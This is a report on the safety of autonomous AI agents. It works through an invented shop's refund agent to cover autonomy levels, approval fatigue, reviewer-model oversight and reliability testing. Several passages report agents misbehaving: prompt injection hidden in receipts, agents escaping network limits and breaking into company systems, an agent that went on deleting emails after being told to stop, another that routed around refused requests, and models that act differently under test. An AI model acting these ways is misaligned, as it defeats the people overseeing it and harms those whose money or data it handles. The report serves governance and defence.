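# Safety and robustness of autonomous AI agents: practices and shared research needs for developers, deployers and regulators

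## What AI agents are and why autonomy changes the safety problem

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out with software tools. A chatbot can explain how to get to Leeds by train, while an agent with the right tools can find the train, buy the ticket and put the journey in a calendar. Companies use agents to write software, search the scientific literature, answer customers and operate ordinary computer programs. In 2025, releases of new agents accelerated sharply and the agents became more autonomous, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

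Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without a person directing or approving each step. The same agent can wait for approval before every purchase or work overnight without supervision. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described a system that carries out an intrusion by itself as more agentic than a chatbot that advises a human hacker, even if both have the same knowledge of hacking techniques.

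Two papers from 2023 set out the safety problem early. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues tied growing agency to how little a system needs to be told about how to reach its goal, how directly it affects the world, how strongly it pursues an objective, and how far ahead it plans. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI asked what each party involved with an agent should do to prevent harm, and argued that at least one person or organisation must be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm the agent causes.

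### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text. The model can only produce text by itself, so developers surround it with software, called scaffolding, that gives it tools, memory and instructions and carries out the actions its text specifies.

Take an invented online shop that uses an agent to settle refund requests. The agent handles 10,000 requests a day and makes about 40 tool calls on each. A tool call is one action through software, such as looking up an order or issuing a payment. A request about a broken lamp might go like this:

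1. The scaffolding sends the model a block of text with the shop's standing instructions, the goal (settle this request under the returns policy), a list of tools and how to call them, and the customer's message.
2. The model writes a tool call, in this case a query to the order database.
3. The scaffolding checks that the agent has permission for the call, runs it, and adds the result to the text.
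4. The model reads the longer text and writes the next call. It may fetch the delivery date, open the photograph of the lamp or look up the customer's earlier claims.
5. The cycle repeats until the model pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to a member of staff, or until the scaffolding reaches a limit on steps or cost.

The model has no direct access to the bank account. Everything it does passes through the scaffolding, so the scaffolding is a natural place to put limits. The model also has no record of earlier steps unless the scaffolding includes them in its input. If the order database returns the wrong order at step 3, that order stays in the model's input for the rest of the case.

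### Who the parties are

Shavit and colleagues name three main parties: the model developer, the "system deployer" that builds and runs a product on top of the model, and the user. They also mention the compute provider, whose machines run the system, and third parties such as the companies an agent deals with. Different firms often do the deployer's two jobs of building and running the product, because a company can buy a finished agent and connect it to its own systems. Casper and Mindermann separate the agent developer from the deployer, which fits the shop better.

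| Party in the shop's case | What it decides | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer: the AI company that trained the language model | The model's general behaviour and the tests before release | The shop's accounts and complaints |
| Agent developer: the software firm that sells the refund agent | The scaffolding, including tool definitions and built-in checks | How the model developer trained the model |
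| Deployer: the shop | Which systems the agent may touch, refund limits, when staff step in | The model's inner workings, or the same fault at another shop |
| Cloud platform: the company whose servers run the agent | Isolation from other systems and access to the network | Whether a particular refund was right |
| User: the customer | The request that starts a run | Nearly everything behind the reply |
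| Outside evaluator: a testing firm or government institute | What to test and by what method | Live use, unless another party grants access |
| Regulator: a consumer or financial authority | Rules, inspections and penalties | Most failures, until someone reports them |

One company can fill several of these roles. A large AI company may train the model, build the agent and run the servers, and a shop with good engineers may write its own scaffolding. The customer counts as the user because they start each run, but the agent works for the shop, and a few customers will try to cheat the shop.

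Outside evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute already test leading models before and after release, and the institute's director, Adam Beaumont, wants many more independent testers, as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. To test the shop's agent, an evaluator would also need access to the shop's tools, or to good copies of them.

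### Five changes that autonomy brings

The refund agent's model chooses the steps for each case as it goes, based on a goal and whatever text it has in front of it. A nightly payments script also moves money unattended, but programmers wrote out every branch, and a colleague can read them. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe many factory robots as highly autonomous but lacking agency, because the robots, although they work without an operator, do so only within the factory and only on the intended product.

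The most obvious change is that an agent's actions take effect before anyone reviews them. The shop's agent makes 400,000 tool calls a day, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 1,100 hours to check one day's work. That figure overstates the difficulty, because most of the calls only read data. But if every request ended in a payment, checking the payments alone would still take 28 hours a day, and ten seconds is not long to judge a refund. So the agent can send £60 to the wrong account, and the shop finds out only when the right customer complains. People may have no chance to step in, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of published evidence by more than 100 experts, treats as the main reason an agent's failures can do more harm than a chatbot's.

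Errors also build up over many steps. Suppose the agent misreads an order for two lamps as two separate orders on its fifth call. Even if it makes no further mistakes in the next 35 calls, it can end up refunding an order that does not exist. A small chance of error on each call becomes a substantial chance over the whole request. Bengio and colleagues found that agents failed more often on longer tasks and that AI systems had trouble recovering from basic errors during long tasks. Their evidence ends before December 2025, and models have improved quickly since. But better models may not reduce the problem as much as hoped if deployers respond by giving them longer tasks.

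A third difference is that much of what an agent reads comes from strangers. The refund agent has to read the customer's message to find the request, and it may also read a courier's note or the text on a photographed receipt. The model receives all of this alongside the shop's instructions, and a dishonest customer can add a line, perhaps in print too faint for a person to notice, telling the agent to approve the full amount. In this attack, called prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent will follow them. Bengio and colleagues consider it particularly hard to defend against because neither the user nor the developer controls that content. An attacker can trick a chatbot in the same way, but a chatbot without a payment tool cannot issue the refund.

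The risk also depends on what the deployer connects to the model, so testing the model alone establishes little about how safe the agent is. An agent that can only read orders and recommend decisions can at worst give staff bad advice, but one with an unlimited payment tool could make a very large payment. The agent's behaviour can change even if the model stays the same. For example, if the shop changed its order database so that prices included tax, an agent that had been adding tax itself would start to refund too much, and no test by the model developer could have caught this error.

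Casper and Mindermann conclude that an agent's behaviour in operation is hard to predict from tests before deployment, and they want risk management to cover the running system as well as the model. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. Model tests are still useful. A model that often misreads a returns policy in the laboratory should not issue refunds, but passing the test is not enough to show that a model will issue them correctly in operation.

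The last change is that no single party sees the whole system. Suppose 30 refunds for 30 different customers go to the same bank card within an hour. The payment company can see the card but not the conversations. The shop has the conversations but may not be comparing them. The model developer may have noticed a similar pattern at another client without knowing that money was involved. Shavit and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get the money back. Each party can blame the others. The model developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the power to make purchases, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent.

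Casper and Mindermann conclude, "No single actor can ensure the reliability, security, and trustworthiness of AI agents." The support for this last change is mostly argument and example, since nobody has measured how much harm the gaps between parties cause. It is hard to see who could measure it at present, because the data are split among those parties.

### From a wrong refund to loss of control

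In a mild case, one customer gets the wrong amount, and the shop corrects it and apologizes. But at the shop's volume, an agent that decides one request in a hundred wrongly affects 100 customers a day. The errors may also fall unevenly. Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems tend to perform worse in languages other than English, so the shop could be refusing valid claims from the same group of customers every week without any single case looking alarming.

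Some failures are irreversible. Bengio and colleagues list a documented case in which an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to a third party's tool, and a later correction cannot make the image private again. Agents in energy management or financial services can do much greater damage. If many organisations use agents built on the same model, those agents may fail in the same way at the same time, although Bengio and colleagues found little evidence so far of such failures in deployed systems.

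The far end of the range is loss of control, a term Bengio and colleagues reserve for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They say this would require capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities. The experts they surveyed disagree widely about the future. Some regard even human extinction as plausible, while others find catastrophe implausible, either because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. These experts differ mainly in their predictions about capabilities, behaviour and deployment, so evidence about today's systems can only partly resolve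 their disagreement.

That summer, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers saw it as the first real loss-of-control scenario, though its immediate consequences were limited. In September, a United Nations panel of 40 experts published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), in which co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system.

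This partly reverses the February judgement, but the definition of loss of control has also changed. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines it as any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This is much broader than the February definition, which required control to be nearly impossible to regain. The summer's events could meet the panel's definition for as long as they lasted, but they do not meet the February one because people stopped them. The summary of the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no probability or date for severe loss of control. The panel warns, however, that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones. According to Rudaw, the panel's earlier preliminary report found no scientific guarantee that agents will obey instructions.

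Bengio himself is less guarded, and told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of the technology (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). He also chaired the February review and sat on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, so agreement among these documents is weaker support than agreement among independent sources would be.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the UN's AI panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about the model and sidelined ordinary corporate liability. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, add that talk of rogue agents can hinder official investigations. Their criticism of the language is reasonable, but the panel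 did address the company's role. It described neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but was more concerned about the possibility that current training methods produce agents that adopt their own goals and conceal their actions.

The two sides therefore disagree most about remedies. If careless oversight caused the problem, established security practice and liability law should do much to fix it. If training caused it, safeguards that hold today may fail against an agent able to understand them and plan around them. Chan and colleagues had already declined to choose between a system's agency and its makers' responsibility, arguing that attributing agency to a system shifts no moral responsibility onto it. The shop does not have to choose either, because it can set an upper limit on the payment tool even though it cannot retrain the model.

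## Deciding how much autonomy to grant and when a person must approve

The shop can cap its refund agent's payments without retraining the model, and can also decide how often the agent must wait for staff approval. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces attempts to grade this kind of choice back to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. Some newer scales for AI agents grade the role left to a person, and others grade the agent itself. A deployer can also grade the agent's individual actions.

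### Three ways of grading

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by what its user still has to do. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. In the shop, their five roles would look like this:

1. **Operator.** A member of staff handles the request and calls on the agent to find the order or draft a reply.
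2. **Collaborator.** They share the work, and the member of staff can edit what the agent has done or take over.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks for advice, for instance on whether a photograph shows damage or ordinary wear.
4. **Approver.** The agent handles the case and involves staff only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
5. **Observer.** Staff can read the log and press an emergency off-switch, but have no other control.

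The refund agent is at level 4 because it settles most requests alone and passes some to staff. Strictly speaking, the user here is the customer, but a shop can't let customers approve their own refunds, so the roles only make sense if they describe the shop's staff.

This scale is most useful to people designing the handover between agent and person. Feng and colleagues also propose that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may run, and issue a new certificate whenever its tools or environment change. But the level doesn't measure how much damage an agent could do, since an agent that sorts complaints into folders and one that sends money abroad can both be at level 4.

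Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score an agent from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how much the agent can change its surroundings, with more weight for surroundings that matter more to people. Goal complexity is how well the agent can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. They give a Waymo self-driving car 2 for generality and 4 for each of the other dimensions. AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy, 2 for goal complexity, 1 for generality, and 1 for efficacy because it can affect nothing outside the game.

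The refund agent would score roughly 4, 3, 3 and 2. Efficacy is hard to score because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, environments where people carry out what the agent proposes, and physical ones, and a bank payment does not fit neatly into any of them. The closest comparison is an older Claude model that could operate a computer, which they gave a 3 for efficacy. By their table, an agent that only recommended small refunds to staff would score 2, only one point lower than an agent that made the payments itself.

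The four scores are still useful to regulators because each points to a different safeguard. Agents with high autonomy need closer monitoring, and those with high efficacy need stronger safety measures. Complex goals make an agent's work harder to check, and a very general agent may not fit the rules of any one industry. The scores do not help an employee decide whether to approve a particular action, such as a refund.

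For that, the shop has to grade actions by their stakes and by whether anyone can undo them. Shavit and colleagues recommended human approval for consequential or irreversible actions, and according to *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), coding agents put such advice into practice with approval prompts and lists of allowed and forbidden commands. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used four categories that people without technical training can recognise: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. The shop's version might look like this:

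| Action by the refund agent | If it goes wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo, unless the agent opens the wrong customer's record | Agent |
| Add a note to the case | Staff can delete the note | Agent |
| Refund £20 to the card that paid | The shop can absorb the loss | Agent, up to a limit |
| Refund £400, or any sum to a new account | The money may be gone | Member of staff |
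| Email a refusal | Nobody can unsend it, but the shop can still pay later | Agent, while staff read a sample |
| Delete a customer's account | The records may be gone for good | Member of staff, if the agent has this tool at all |

Such a table treats each action separately, so thirty refunds of £20 to the same card would all be under the limit. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that limits have to cover everything an agent could achieve by chaining permitted actions, so the shop needs a limit on totals as well as on single payments.

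### The dispute over full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue against building agents at the highest level of autonomy. They reviewed agent products, industry surveys and earlier research, and listed 14 values that agents can serve or damage. They concluded that greater autonomy increases both benefits and risks for some values, such as efficiency, but mainly adds risk for safety, security and privacy.

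Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers can block dangerous behaviour in advance, for example by preventing contact with outside parties, as long as they write all the code an agent can run. An agent that writes and runs its own code can cause breaches that its developers did not foresee, and it might override the limits they set. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit that would justify building such agents, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another.

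The paper relies on documents and reasoning and does not measure harm at different levels of autonomy. It has since gained some support, because the OpenAI agents that escaped their restrictions in the summer of 2026 broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell and her co-authors wrote the paper.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues' text defines it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels applies the label to any agent that creates and runs new code. Ordinary coding agents are therefore fully autonomous under the table, even if a programmer approves every command, while the text's definition excludes a coding agent confined to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Feng and colleagues' observer level depends only on whether a person can step in, regardless of whether the agent writes code.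 The refund agent chooses its steps but has to use the tools it was given, which puts it one level below the top of Mitchell and colleagues' table. It would stay at that level even if the shop dismissed everyone who supervised it.

Some defenders of full autonomy argue that complete agents would help us understand human intelligence, or that strong AI could offset human error. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over AI with general human abilities. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that the dangers are genuine but argues for agents with more limited autonomy, which would act within a delegated scope, identify themselves with authenticated credentials and have a duty of loyalty to the people they act for.

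Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reject full autonomy as a goal unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its behaviour is robustly aligned with what people want, and its capabilities are significantly limited. Feng and colleagues allow observer-level agents in closed environments, and where the material is so complex that human intervention would make the result worse. The second exception matters most to deployers because they can test it. If the people who approve an agent's actions catch few of the bad ones, their involvement adds less safety than Mitchell and colleagues hope.

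### Letting autonomy grow with performance

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) describes the rush to full autonomy as premature, which leaves room for more autonomy later. Several designs from 2026 describe how an agent could earn it. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), each of an agent's skills has one of four trust levels. At the first level, the agent drafts actions but never carries them out. At the second, a person approves each draft. At the third, the agent acts while a person checks a sample, and at the fourth, it acts freely and people audit the results afterwards. Because trust is set separately for each skill, the refund agent could answer questions about late parcels by itself while still only drafting replies to customers who threaten to sue. Refunds above a threshold need approval regardless of the agent's record.

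*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) requires evidence that an agent is competent at the particular skill, and a recorded decision by a person, before the agent is promoted. Demotion is automatic when quality falls. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which covers agents that repair computer networks, also makes demotion automatic, and its criteria for promotion include how often people override the agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that the agent must not judge whether its own evidence is good enough, so the shop should rely on payment logs and complaints rather than the agent's account of its performance.

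The middle position is sensible, but a good record does not limit the worst case. The refund agent might handle 50,000 requests well and then meet the first customer who knows how to hide instructions in a receipt. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* therefore separates how likely the agent is to misuse its authority, which its record helps estimate, from how much it could do if that estimate is wrong, which a fixed ceiling determines. If good performance can remove the last ceiling, the guarantee is only as strong as it would be at the highest stage the agent could reach. The shop might raise the limit on unapproved refunds from £50 to £100 after a good quarter, but it should decide beforehand on a maximum that no record can raise.

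A low override rate could mean that the agent makes few mistakes, but it could also mean that staff have stopped reading what they approve.

### What people let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports on how people use agents built on the company's Claude models. It draws on two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. Anthropic could see the context of each call but could not join the calls into whole sessions. The second is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the company could follow sessions from start to finish. Claude sorted and scored the data because privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting it.

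New Claude Code users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. This share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

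This may be right, but the evidence for it is limited. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was about danger. People who interrupt are paying attention to their work, but they may not be watching for harm. Those who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, and Anthropic notes that they may take on harder tasks.

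Of the customers' tool calls, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Sending an email to a customer counted as irreversible. Claude tended to label calls as involving a person when none was involved, so the true share is probably below 73%. The figures also come from a single provider, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Agents that make many calls count for more in the sample. Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, and it suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security tests.

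*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) gives more recent figures. It reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which give it broad power over a computer. These measures differ from February's, so they do not establish a trend, but they suggest that many people find the prompts a nuisance.

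Developers do not necessarily want less control over coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers about giving these agents more autonomy, and 59% of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. One developer wanted to decide exactly what the agent could touch "without having to supervise every action."

### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests tend to accept them without checking, a problem known as approval fatigue. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its August article. A high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would accept them too.

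Planting a dangerous command is a better test of whether people catch one. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks, and in each session it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was about to replace the prompts with its own product, so it had an interest in the result. But neither limitation easily explains why testers did worse as the session went on.

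People did much better in Yan's experiment. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. They saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language about familiar matters, while Anthropic's testers saw computer commands and often many more of them. Neither experiment tested the effect of each difference separately, so the reason for the gap is uncertain.

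Unclear approval prompts also cause trouble outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, and even a short, routine-looking command can start a script that does almost anything.

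Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. People are often reluctant to admit such habits, so the true figures may be higher. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which suggests people save their attention for the requests that seem to matter.

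Extra approval prompts can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that asks a person five times with one that asks hundreds of times and so lets a malicious action slip through among the routine ones. Its results come from modelling, not from a study of people. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

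### How much the shop can check

At 30 seconds per decision, checking all 400,000 of the refund agent's daily tool calls would take about 3,300 hours, which would require more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts. Anthropic's study suggests that 0.8% of the agent's actions would be irreversible. Checking only those would mean 3,200 approvals a day, or about 27 hours of work for four people. Each person would still make 800 decisions a day, and Anthropic's testers were already missing nearly everything after 50.

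The 0.8% figure is probably too low for this shop anyway. If each of the 10,000 daily requests ends with an email to the customer, at least 2.5% of the calls are irreversible by Anthropic's standard, and checking them would take 83 hours a day. The shop also has to consider the stakes. If it required approval only for large refunds and refunds to new accounts, and these made up 5% of requests, staff would make 500 decisions a day, which would take about four hours. But the shop would have to accept that some customers will receive a mistaken email.

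*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests ways to keep reviewers alert, such as rotating them between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and making sure they do not benefit from what they approve. The shop could also copy Anthropic's experiment and occasionally slip in a refund that staff should refuse. If they approve it, the shop learns, without losing money, that staff approval is a weaker safeguard than it thought.

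Anthropic advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action an agent takes. It sells agents and would benefit from a less strict rule, but its evidence on this point is fairly convincing. A legal duty of human oversight that a company could meet with thousands of hurried approvals would protect few people.

### Alternatives to approving every action

One alternative is to approve a plan before the work starts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger, but they are evidently reading the plans. Approving plans suits long and varied jobs. It would help less with ordinary refunds, which all follow much the same plan, though a manager could usefully approve the agent's plan for refunding 2,000 customers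 after a product recall.

Another approach is to have agents ask for approval only before risky or unusual actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents can edit files in the user's project without asking. They must always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because doing so could change their own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off other confirmations.

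This works only if the software recognises the risky actions. Yan had a language model sort tools by their consequences, then simulated a ban on each category. The simulated bans missed 14% of the tools they should have covered. The shop's task is easier because a payment limit is a number, which ordinary code can enforce.

Letting users write the rules themselves worked badly in Yan's experiment. The 35 participants who set rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than those who were asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

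Agents can also stop and ask unprompted. In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments. An agent will not ask if it is confidently wrong or is following a dishonest customer's hidden instructions. Even telling an agent to ask does not guarantee that it will. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. The shop should therefore build the approval step into the scaffolding, so that a large payment cannot go out until someone has approved it.

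Refusing a request may not stop an agent from trying another approach. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software let people distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach.

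The last alternative is to give most of the reviewing to another model, as Claude Code does in its auto mode. Anthropic describes the process:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. A reviewing model examines everything else. It first gives a quick yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick check raises an alarm, the model considers the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
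4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to a person.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. The agent therefore cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and instructions hidden in a web page do not reach the reviewer directly.

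On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, this process blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of the real cases in which the agent had gone too far, but there were only 52 such cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. In the later experiment with planted commands, auto mode blocked 89%, while the testers blocked 13.6%.

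Auto mode looks much better than review by a tired person, but it may be worse than review by a careful one. Anthropic acknowledged this when it introduced the feature, writing that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully. A reviewing model may also share the agent's weaknesses. If the shop used the same model as both agent and reviewer, it might misread the same clause of the returns policy in both roles.

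Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The shop could divide the work similarly. A reviewing model could check the small refunds while staff give their full attention to the 500 large or unusual ones.

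## Testing whether an agent is reliable enough to deploy

The shop now plans to have staff decide 500 large or unusual requests a day and leave the other 9,500 or so to the agent and a reviewing model. Before launch, the shop needs to know how often the agent will get those requests wrong. Developers usually report an average success rate, the share of test tasks that the agent completes. That is enough to reject a bad agent, but two agents with the same average can differ in whether they fail on the same requests each time, how they cope with a slow database or an oddly worded complaint, and how much damage their failures do.

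### Errors over many steps

An agent's success rate for a whole task can be much lower than its success rate per step. If the refund agent gets each of its 40 tool calls right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets all 40 right is 0.99 to the 40th power, or 67%. At 99.9% per call the chance is 96%, which still means an error in about 400 requests a day. For 99.9% of requests to contain no error, the agent could make only about one mistake in 40,000 calls.

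This calculation assumes that every call has the same chance of error, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat it only as a baseline, because real agents break these assumptions. An agent that misreads an order can reread it and correct itself, which raises the true success rate above the calculated one. If errors cluster in a few difficult requests, the same number of errors also spoils fewer requests than the formula predicts. But agents often do worse after an error. Wang and colleagues cite an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that drop.

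An agent that can correct its own errors can be much more likely to avoid irreversible failures. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. Their agent has a 3% chance of introducing an error at each step, and an error has a 5% chance of causing an irreversible failure at each step it remains uncorrected. Over 100 steps, an agent that never corrects its errors has about a 10% chance of avoiding such a failure. If it has a 25% chance of correcting an error at each step, that rises to about 60%.

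Wang and colleagues also traced the errors in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In the median run, the original error occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents received information that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model labelled the runs. The sample excludes runs in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed, so the study can't show how often agents recover, but it suggests a useful test. The shop could make one order look like two at first, put the correct record where the agent will see it later, and check whether the agent changes its mind.

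Requiring high reliability also limits an agent to shorter tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete 90% of tasks only if they were about nine minutes long, and 99% only if they were shorter than a minute. The constant rate is probably too simple, because it implies that tasks must be about three times shorter for an agent to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, while *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they had to be four to six times shorter.

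Ord later concluded that an agent's failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Zhao also found in experiments that two open models did worse on the same opening steps when the task required twice as many steps in total. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect.

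The kind of task also affects how much success rates fall as tasks get longer. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the average success rate of ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones, but scores for extracting structured information hardly changed. The shop should therefore test complete refund requests of realistic length, since good results on ten-call fragments may not predict good results on whole requests.

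### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter measure than average success. The test gives an agent a shop's or an airline's database, a set of rules, and a customer played by a language model. The measure, pass^k, is the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. Programmers often use pass@k instead, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, because they can keep whichever version of the code works. A shop can't choose among attempts in this way, because each refund its agent issues takes effect.

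Two agents with the same 90% average success rate can have different pass^8 scores. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.9 to the eighth power, or 0.43, while one that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth scores 0.90.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and works out what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

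pass^k for one task = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so its pass^2 on that task is 54%. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3 by the average success rate, so an agent that always repeats its successes scores 1.

GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight of eight attempts, was about 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. More recent agents show a similar pattern on software tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, an organisation that tests leading models, reports that on tasks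 that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

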